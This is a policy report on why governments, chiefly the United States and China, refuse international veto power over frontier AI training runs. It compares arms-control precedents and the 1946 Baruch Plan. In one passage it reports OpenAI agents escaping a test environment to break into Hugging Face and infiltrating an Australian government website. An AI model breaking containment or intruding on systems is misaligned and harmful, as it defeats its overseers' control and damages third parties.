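# Why states refuse to give an international body veto power over frontier AI development

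## What an international veto would mean and how governments have answered

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. The UN Security Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023, according to *AI leaders to brief UN* in The Straits Times. Diplomats have argued ever since over how much say the rest of the world should have in what those companies do. The most demanding answer is an international veto, which would give a body outside the state binding power to forbid the training or release of an AI system, whatever that state's government wants. No state with leading developers has accepted one. The United States has repeatedly and bluntly rejected international control of AI. China supports a framework within the United Nations but has not offered to let outsiders stop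 its own developers.

### What there would be to stop

A company makes an AI model through a training run, a very large computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. He thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. The data centre for such a run would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply, and would require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

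These estimates date from September 2024, but they explain why would-be regulators focus on the training run. A frontier run takes months, only a few companies can afford one, and it needs chips that very few firms can make. Belfield counted one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, against 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states restrict nuclear exports. An inspector would have five or ten firms to watch. Belfield also noted that regulating by computing power would be much less appealing if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let a developer reach the same capability with less conspicuous hardware.

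Belfield argued for intervening before training because developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, or even released it, and by then thieves may be able to steal the weights. Regulators therefore use the amount of computation as a proxy for a danger they cannot yet measure. In 2024 the usual threshold was 10²⁶ operations.

The argument for an international veto rests on harms that cross borders. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that no country could contain the risks by itself. He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In one recent case, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks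 as systems grow more powerful*, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had also infiltrated an Australian government website in June. Australia had no say in how OpenAI trained that agent, but a veto would not necessarily have helped, since a body with the power to forbid the training run might well have approved it.

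### How a veto differs from advice, standards and national rules

The international bodies that already deal with AI mostly advise. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for example, assesses evidence, and governments may ignore what it finds. International standards go a little further by giving everyone the same tests or definitions, but each state still chooses whether to adopt them and how to enforce them. National regulation can be as strict as any veto, but the government that imposes it can also lift it.

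An international veto would give a body outside the state the final decision on frontier AI development. Its most likely form is prior approval, also called licensing, which forbids an activity until some body permits it. When an outside body gains a say over decisions a state used to make alone, the state's loss is called the sovereignty cost. A veto over training runs would put that loss near its maximum.

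MacCarthy (2026) argued in *How the US and China Can Step Back* that the United States already runs a "de-facto licensing regime" in which officials use export controls to decide which American models the public may have, which only approved users may have, and which nobody may have. China, he wrote, is moving toward a similar mechanism. If he is right, both governments have accepted that a public authority may block a model. Their resistance to an international veto is then not hostility to licensing itself, but a dispute over whether anyone other than their own officials could hold that power.

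### Three proposals

Belfield's scheme builds the veto up from national law. Companies would first notify their own government of a planned frontier run. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do, and in time the regulator might have to approve each run in advance. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national regimes. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency would judge national regulators rather than individual training runs. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a state without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. Losing those imports would be a serious threat to countries that depend on foreign suppliers, but much less so to the United States, whose own export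 controls the agreement would extend.

A more drastic idea is to confine the most dangerous work, research on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), to one secure international laboratory and ban it everywhere else. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, traced this "Island" model to Ian Hogarth, chair of the British government's AI Safety Institute. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has backed a similar "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. The veto would be a standing ban on this research outside the laboratory, and the states running the laboratory would decide what happens inside it. Wasil pointed out that such a ban requires some way of finding unauthorised projects, and that bodies like the IAEA cannot punish violators themselves. They report to the Security Council and depend on its members to act.

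The proposal with the most political support falls far short of a veto. In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called for mandatory independent safety tests before developers deploy new models and for international reporting of incidents, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). More than 20 leaders endorsed the call, which also urges UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The power to convene states would not let it overrule them. Mandatory testing could become a veto if somebody gained the power to act on a failed test, but American officials have made plain that they do not want to move in that direction.

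### The United States

The American position predates this year's incidents. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" international bodies' attempts to impose global governance on AI (Digital Watch, *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*).

Michael Kratsios repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He said that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and he described some international efforts as "a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also said that centralised management in the name of safety raises the danger that governments will use these tools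 for "tyrannical control". This is a serious objection to a veto, because a body able to halt any frontier project in the world would itself concentrate a great deal of power.

In early June Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said that the White House "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he left room for coordination with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. Nextgov, in *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), linked this scepticism to a fear that adversaries such as Russia and China would shape any standards an international body set. On 25 June the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, said "We must dispel the myth of AI global governance", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He named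 the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded.

On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Kratsios took the same position at the Security Council the next day and added, MeriTalk reported, that "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator." Anews quoted him as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He also saw no reason to pause development.

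Trump gave a different reason after his meeting with Xi Jinping that week. The two governments agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but Trump wanted no deeper cooperation. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to The Irish Times. Unlike Kratsios's argument from self-government, this reason applies only while the United States is ahead.

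### China

Chinese officials publicly endorse global governance of AI. The fullest recent statement is *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo* (2026), an August speech by the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs. Sun called the United Nations the "main channel" for governing AI and quoted Xi's demand that states "ensure that AI remains under human control at all times". He asked for universally accepted rules and "equal decision-making" among countries, and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI resources. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date".

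In UN practice a text passes by consensus when no state objects, so a framework based on consensus would let China block any decision it disliked. An international veto would take that protection away. Sun also insisted on respect for "the sovereignty of all countries", though in a passage about culture and values. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) reports that China asked for equal sovereignty in AI in a position paper submitted in July to a UN meeting on digital security. These positions do not exclude binding rules, but they are hard to reconcile with a body that could overrule China.

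China responded more sharply to talk of a slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace worldwide and continued limits on chip sales to China. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Guo was answering a proposal that combined a general slowdown with measures to keep China behind, and he did not say what China would do if the terms were equal, so his reply was not necessarily a refusal to slow down. On 15 September he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" (Xinhua, 2026, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*).

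### Other governments

Russia came closest to the American view. Its deputy representative told the Security Council that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue must be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to the Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, wanted states to write common rules within the UN. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency next year, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Neither minister is on record there as offering to let an outside body forbid a training run.

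The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it is a law the EU made to regulate its own market. Chatham House, a London research institute, described the EU as retreating from safety toward "competitiveness" under pressure from industry and for fear of an American backlash. Common Dreams reported that at the February summit, which India hosted, the Indian technology minister spoke of "huge consensus" on the closing declaration and hoped that more than 80 countries would endorse it. This shows interest in a common text but is weak evidence about whether India would obey a regulator.

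In principle, states without frontier developers should find a veto easiest to accept. It would give them a say over American and Chinese projects and restrict them little, since they have no frontier runs of their own. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN to consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, citing the climate regime as a precedent. Yet many such states have been cautious. Chatham House attributed this to their dependence on American or Chinese technology, with worry about access reducing their appetite for strict rules. By late June, more than 20 countries had also backed Washington's declaration on AI "opportunity", by Landau's count.

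### How much the statements prove

In all these exchanges, officials were responding to speeches, summit declarations and calls to explore an institution, not voting on a draft treaty that included a veto. Their refusal of a veto is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for some governments than for others. A government that rejects any global regulator would surely reject one with power over its leading companies, so refusal is close to certain for the United States and nearly as certain for Russia. For China, the inference rests on its insistence on consensus and sovereignty. There is little evidence for Britain, France and India, and they might accept a veto offered on good terms.

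Governments' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. Chatham House described a deadlock between the two leading powers. It argued that the United States, which hosts most of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. It also argued that China cannot accept verification (checks on whether a party is keeping an agreement) that would give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. In its view, each country hopes that advanced AI will bring an advantage no rival could match. Chatham House concluded that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both at present and that durable governance may come only after a crisis. The American half of this account fits Trump's remark about leading. The Chinese half is harder to confirm because neither Sun nor Guo mentioned weights or inspections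 in the statements above, though a government with that worry would have little reason to make it public.

States could refuse for several reasons, which call for different remedies. A state may object to losing control, and it would lose more with each step from notification to prior approval. The nuclear powers never accepted such a loss for their own weapons programmes. A state may also fear that a rival will keep training in secret, or that the inspections meant to prevent this will expose its own secrets. Inspectors might be unable to verify limits on training at all. AI also has military value, and governments protect the firms that build it. Rivals might use an approval process to delay one another. In the United States, the Senate would have to approve any treaty. However, great powers have sometimes let foreign inspectors into their most sensitive sites for arms control.

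## What each step from notification to prior approval takes from a state

Governments often accept outside obligations, so a general dislike of international rules cannot explain why states resist a veto over AI. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other count missiles, and most countries let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants. How much a state loses depends on which decisions it hands over and to whom.

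### Sovereignty cost

Political scientists who study international law distinguish several levels of sovereignty cost. A state loses little when it accepts an outcome on one issue that it would not have chosen, such as a lower tariff. It loses more when it gives up authority over a whole field of decisions, and more again when outsiders interfere in the relationship between a government and its citizens or territory. The loss tends to be greatest in matters of national security.

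How much a state gives up also depends on how firmly an agreement binds it, how precise the rules are, and how much authority the agreement delegates to third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. These features can vary separately. The American and Soviet missile ceilings of the 1970s were binding and fairly precise, but each government interpreted them for itself and no agency could overrule it. The loss from delegation is the hardest of the three to estimate, because a state cannot know when it signs how the third party will use its authority ten years later.

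Treaties can harm a state in other ways too. An inspector may carry away a design, or a rival may gain an advantage while the state complies. A state could suffer these losses without losing control, or the reverse.

States accept these burdens because they want commitments from the other side. Guzman (2003) describes monitoring, compulsory dispute settlement and formal treaty status as tools that make a promise more credible by increasing what a state loses by breaking it. So the features that make an agreement intrusive are often the same ones that make a rival's commitment valuable.

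### From a day's warning to international ownership

Arms control has precedents for nearly every degree of intrusion. The steps below run roughly from least to most demanding, though a government might reasonably reverse the order of some adjacent steps.

The mildest step is notification. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other the planned date, launch area and impact area of any strategic ballistic missile launch at least 24 hours ahead. A state that gives this notice loses the element of surprise, but it still decides whether to launch, and the other side has no right to object.

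Data exchange requires a state to report its holdings regularly. Under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, each member had to report every year how many tanks, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons it held, and where. The state gives up privacy about its strength and officially declares figures that others may later prove false.

A state may also agree not to obstruct another state's monitoring. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, the two superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other "national technical means", or to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The satellites would have flown overhead without the treaty, but each government gave up the freedom to hide the relevant activities on its own soil.

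Under scheduled inspection, a government no longer has sole control over who enters the inspected sites. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, accept the IAEA's accounting and inspection, known as safeguards. Inspectors visit declared plants, usually with a day to a week of notice, to compare the records with the material and take measurements. Private operators must answer to people their own parliament did not appoint. But the government knows which sites the inspectors will visit and can prepare for them.

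Challenge inspection takes away a state's power to choose which places outsiders inspect. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate how much the inspectors see, but it may not refuse the inspection. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how a great power would respond to one.

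Permanent monitoring takes away the time between visits when no inspectors are present. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, American inspectors continuously monitored the gates of a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Still, a government might prefer a fixed post at one gate to a challenge inspection that could happen anywhere.

Prior approval has a small precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member that wants to use a former chemical weapons factory for peaceful production must ask the conference of all members, which decides whether to allow it and on what conditions. Russia obtained permission for several plants. The state loses the power to decide for itself, but only over factories whose original purpose it had already renounced.

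Under international ownership, a state has no project of its own to license. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international owner, but states never adopted it. Europe has a weaker version. The 1957 treaty that founded Euratom, the European atomic energy community, makes fissile material in civilian use the property of the Community, but gives those who hold it an almost unlimited right to use and consume it. The members therefore kept most of the control, which presumably mattered more to them than legal title.

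### The same training run under each step

Suppose a company in country A has the chips, electricity and staff to begin a frontier training run on 1 March, and A's government does not object. Country B is a rival with its own developers. In each row, both countries belong to an agreement that includes that row's step and all the milder ones.

| Step | What outsiders know | Who decides whether to train | Earliest start |
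|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The date, site and approximate size of the run, shortly before it begins | A and its company | 1 March |
| Data exchange | Also how many advanced chips A has, and where | A and its company | 1 March |
| Unobstructed monitoring | Also what satellites show of buildings, cooling and power supply | A and its company | 1 March |
| Scheduled inspection | Also what records and equipment at declared data centres show at the next visit | A and its company | 1 March |
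| Challenge inspection | Also what inspectors find at any other site that B names | A and its company | 1 March |
| Permanent monitoring | Also what monitors at the data centre observe throughout the run | A and its company | 1 March |
| Prior approval | The full plan and the argument that it is safe, before the run | The international body | The day the body approves, if it does |
| International ownership | Everything, because the body runs the project | The international body | Whenever the body chooses |

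B learns more with each step, but A's company can still start on 1 March at every step short of prior approval. An agreement could also cap the size of training runs, and A could not lawfully exceed that cap at any step. But A would have accepted the limit knowingly, and would judge for itself whether a planned run fell below it. If A misread the rule or lied, the others would find out afterwards and decide how to respond. A cap may therefore greatly reduce a state's AI capability while delegating very little authority.

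### Why prior approval differs in kind

Under prior approval, A has to wait, which can be a serious disadvantage in a fast-moving field. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) estimated that American models were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A three-month review that applied only to American developers would use up more than two-fifths of that lead. If Chinese developers waited just as long, the lead would survive, so the disadvantage of waiting depends heavily on whether each side believes that the other is waiting too.

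Prior approval also changes what the outsider has to decide. An arms inspector establishes facts, such as how many missiles are in a shed or how much uranium is in a store, even if they are hard to find out. A licensing body would judge whether a proposed training run is acceptably safe, and two honest experts may disagree about that after reading the same documents. The burden of proof would also shift to the applicant, which would have to show that its project deserves a licence, whereas a state that accuses another of cheating needs evidence of a breach.

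Finke supports an agreement to limit AI development, but he too hesitated to delegate this sort of judgment. He considered letting a council of experts decide when the world had become safe enough to relax a cap on computing power. He observed that the council and a government might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently, or that one might be more cautious than the other. He expected states to see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty and to become less likely to join. In his final recommendation, a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the cap, but the member states have to agree to them.

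What happens when the international body makes no decision also matters. When a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention demands a challenge inspection, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and the plant can keep working in the meantime. Under prior approval, an application that receives no answer remains unapproved, so a divided or understaffed body could stop a training run without deciding that it was dangerous, unless its rules treated no answer as approval.

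The distinction is less sharp in practice. If B threatened severe sanctions as soon as its monitors saw the run begin, A might hold back just as it would after a refusal. Conversely, a licensing body that approved almost every application within a week might trouble A less than repeated challenge inspections. But when A signs, it cannot be sure that the body will stay so lenient. The chemical weapons precedent is only modestly reassuring, because permission under that convention is an exception to a ban that members had already accepted, whereas no leading AI power has renounced frontier AI.

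### Where the US–China arrangements stand

The agreements on AI between the United States and China so far scarcely reach the first step. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026) reports that, before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a way to share information about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He said the two leading AI powers needed more transparency between them.

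The agreement that followed set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes the official wording from both governments. The main difference is that the American text says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text says AI. The passages on AI do not define an incident or oblige either government to report one. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel.

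The closest Cold War precedent is a 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of accidents with nuclear weapons that might lead to war. It dealt with accidents after they happened, and the AI channel has the same purpose. In the example above, B would therefore hear nothing on 1 March, but it might get a call in June if A's new model had broken into a power company. That call could still be valuable. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in the Straits Times, pointed out that if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. Both sides have an interest in avoiding that confusion, and neither has to let the other influence its training runs.

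Bessent set out a broader programme on 10 November. It included exchanges on how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to preserve human control, but he did not say whether the incident channel was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). In the exchange on evaluation, the governments would share methods. It would become a data exchange in the arms-control sense only if they also handed over results for particular models.

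The two sides were expected to settle the details of the channel at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). The announcements from Shenzhen were about other things. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump their countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Back in Washington on 20 November, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

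That understanding might matter a great deal in a war, but it takes almost no control from either government. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Each can decide for itself what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough.

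Trump went further on the same day, announcing that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timetable or application. The announcement is still a change for Trump, who had insisted that regulating AI would hold back American innovation and help China. Earlier in November, he had told CBS that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position", Khaleej Times reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve such talks, but considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

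China already faces one form of prior approval from outside, to which it did not consent. Chinese buyers need American licences for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they may buy. On 16 November the US Commerce Department also tightened controls on chips that Chinese customers rent through data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said that Chinese firms were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply, though he had an interest in presenting the policy as firm and harmless to American business. If he was right about the motive, China has responded to a foreign licence by looking for a way to do without it. China might resist an international licence less if it had helped to design it, but this experience gives Beijing little reason to welcome another outside authority over its computing power.

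### What an exit clause buys

A state can reduce its sovereignty cost by keeping the right to leave. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that they mostly regulated how a dissatisfied member could leave. None specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. Several nuclear treaties use nearly the same wording, which allows a state to withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 required six months' notice, and its successor, New START, required three.

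In practice, a state that wants to leave a treaty decides for itself whether its supreme interests are at stake. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, after President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered defences against missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Leaving is much harder without an exit clause, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties then generally requires the consent of all parties, unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The Convention also makes a narrow exception for fundamental changes in circumstances that the parties did not foresee.

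Finke designed an exit from an agreement in which China and the members of NATO would cap the computing power used to train an AI system. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred.

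He derived the four months from construction times. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a run at the limit and started to build a data centre, the members would therefore have time to free themselves from the cap before the newcomer caught up. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, falling at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements.

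This notice period suits the danger from an outsider better than the danger from a fellow member. A cap on training does not by itself stop a state from buying chips, building data centres and collecting data. A member could do all this while complying, give notice, and begin an enormous training run four months later. Its partners would have only those four months to respond, so each would have reason to keep its own facilities ready, which would preserve much of the competition that the agreement was meant to slow. A longer notice period would protect the partners better but also bind each state for longer. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months' notice and keeps a member that is at war bound until the war ends. No nuclear-armed state has signed it, though the requirement to disarm is a much larger objection for those states than the notice period.

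A fixed expiry date has a similar weakness. Finke warned that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand, and that companies would know when to lobby governments against renewal. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and number of warships, one member's notice could end the treaty for everyone once the initial term ran out. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

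Treaties can keep nearly all their members even when they allow withdrawal. Of the NPT's roughly 190 parties, only North Korea has invoked the withdrawal clause. It did so in 1993, but reversed course before the notice period ended, and again in 2003, though many governments do not recognise that departure. No member has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin admitted as Russia's president that his country had violated it. A state that finds a treaty intolerable may stay in it and cheat, whereas an open departure at least gives the other members warning. Finke expected violations to become more likely when an agreement preserves too little sovereignty.

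If an exit clause let a state leave a licensing body on four months' notice, the body could delay a training run by four months but couldn't prevent it, though leaving would damage the state's reputation. The United States might find this much easier to accept than a permanent veto, but other countries could rely on it less for the same reason. Some proposals would address this weakness by giving signatories keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. A government that withdrew would regain its legal freedom, but it might still need its former partners' keys to use its own chips.

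## Why no nuclear agency ever licensed the weapon states' programs

Governments have seriously negotiated over an international veto only once. Between 1946 and 1949 the United Nations discussed placing atomic energy, including the American bomb, under an authority that no single government could overrule. The talks failed, and a decade later states founded the IAEA, which has never had a say in whether the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China may make weapons.

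### Why American experts distrusted inspection

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy on international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three industrial executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority in Tennessee. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, first considered a treaty in which states would renounce the bomb and admit inspectors.

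The consultants concluded unanimously that inspection could not be the main safeguard. Generating electricity from uranium and making bombs involve much of the same mining, refining and reactor work, so inspectors would have to find out what each operator meant to do with the material. One estimate called for 300 inspectors at a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. The consultants doubted that able people would take such dreary work, and they expected Americans to resent foreign inspectors as much as anyone else would. An inspection agency that did no research would also fall behind, because it could not search for a factory that used a method it didn't know about.

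They gave more weight to the political objection. As long as governments could lawfully run plants easily converted to weapons production, each would suspect the others and so have a reason to start a secret weapons programme.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, according to the chapter on its functions in Atomic Archive's copy of the report. It would also run the plants that made bomb material, while nations and companies kept the less dangerous work. Inspection would then be much simpler, because any government operating a plutonium reactor would be in violation, whatever its intentions.

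The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, so that whoever controlled uranium controlled the route to the bomb. Barnard and colleagues admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if clay or iron could also sustain one.

The United States would have given up its monopoly in exchange for this security. In a later passage that the Atomic Archive also reprints, the consultants wrote that they expected any plan of international control to hasten the monopoly's end. Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing the facts needed for the first negotiations might save a well-equipped country up to one of the five years it would need to build a bomb. But the committee pointed out that the United States need not stop making bombs when the new agency opened. The plan would require it to stop at some stage, and the American government would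 decide when.

### Baruch's plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) attributed the choice partly to Congress's trust in Baruch. He had assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that he would not disclose anything without safeguards or agree to anything without Congress's consent.

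On 14 June 1946, Baruch proposed to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority own or manage every atomic activity that might endanger world security and "control, inspect, and license" the rest (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Licensing, the less strict form of control, would have applied to research reactors, radioactive tracers and some power production. A government could not have applied for a licence to produce bomb material in quantity, because only the authority would have been allowed to produce it.

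Baruch added punishment for violations to the consultants' plan. They had left enforcement out on purpose, to avoid terms that suggested distrust of the Soviet Union. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto enforcement. This veto protects a state from an international body, unlike the veto this report discusses, which would bind the state. Baruch wanted to suspend the Security Council veto for atomic offences, which included running a dangerous project without a licence. He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb within twelve months, too short a time for a long debate. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately criticised the clause as "unrealistic".

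In return, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after states had agreed on a system of control and punishments and put it into effect.

### The Soviet objections

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each state would then pass laws to punish its own violators. Committees would work out international control separately. *A forerunner of the NPT?*, a 1986 memoir by Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who had advised the French delegation, described this as unilateral American disarmament with no international check.

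The Soviet government saw the American order of events as equally one-sided. On 29 October its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was meant to preserve the American atomic monopoly. His case was reasonable, because the Authority would have begun with a survey of the world's uranium, bringing foreign staff into the Soviet Union long before the United States had to surrender its last bomb. The Soviet Union had no atomic weapons and relied on the secrecy of its factory and base locations for protection against an American attack. In November 1949 Soviet delegates were still quoting Acheson's letter about continued bomb production, and an American delegate complained again that they were quoting it out of context.

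The Soviets also objected to who would run the proposed agency. Only Poland sided with them in the commission, and the other nine members leaned towards the United States, so Moscow could expect to lose most votes in an authority without a Security Council veto. It had made that veto a major condition of joining the UN in 1945, and Gromyko told the commission that states should resist any attempt to weaken the rule of unanimity. In a General Assembly debate recorded in the United Nations' *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949), Vladimir Clementis of Czechoslovakia, by then a Soviet ally, called the agency a "super-trust" under a majority that the United States would dominate. He asked why states should abandon a substantial part of their sovereignty to it.

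Soviet officials disliked foreign management no matter who supplied the managers. In October 1946, the diplomat Arkady Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". In 1947, Gromyko called foreign management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Kratsios now makes much the same argument for the United States.

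The Soviet attitude to inspection is harder to determine. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported Gromyko as saying in July 1946 that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee security. His government softened its position that autumn. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, traces the change through cables from Stalin's papers. On 12 October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. But Molotov placed these bodies within "the Security Council system", where his government could block action against itself.

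### The vote, and whether either side wanted agreement

The commission approved the American principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Baruch had insisted on the vote to make the Soviet government take a clear position, and resigned soon afterwards. The Security Council sent the matter back to the commission for more work. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve the commission's reports, and the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in a non-binding vote of 40 to 6. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, less than three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

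Before then, the Soviet Union had made a more substantial offer. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed an International Control Commission whose own inspectors would periodically visit mines and plants, check stocks and accounts, and investigate suspected violations. The commission could recommend measures to governments and to the Security Council, but every facility would remain under national control. Gromyko ruled out continuous inspection, arguing that it would turn into management. He also insisted that the ban on atomic weapons take effect before states concluded the agreement on control.

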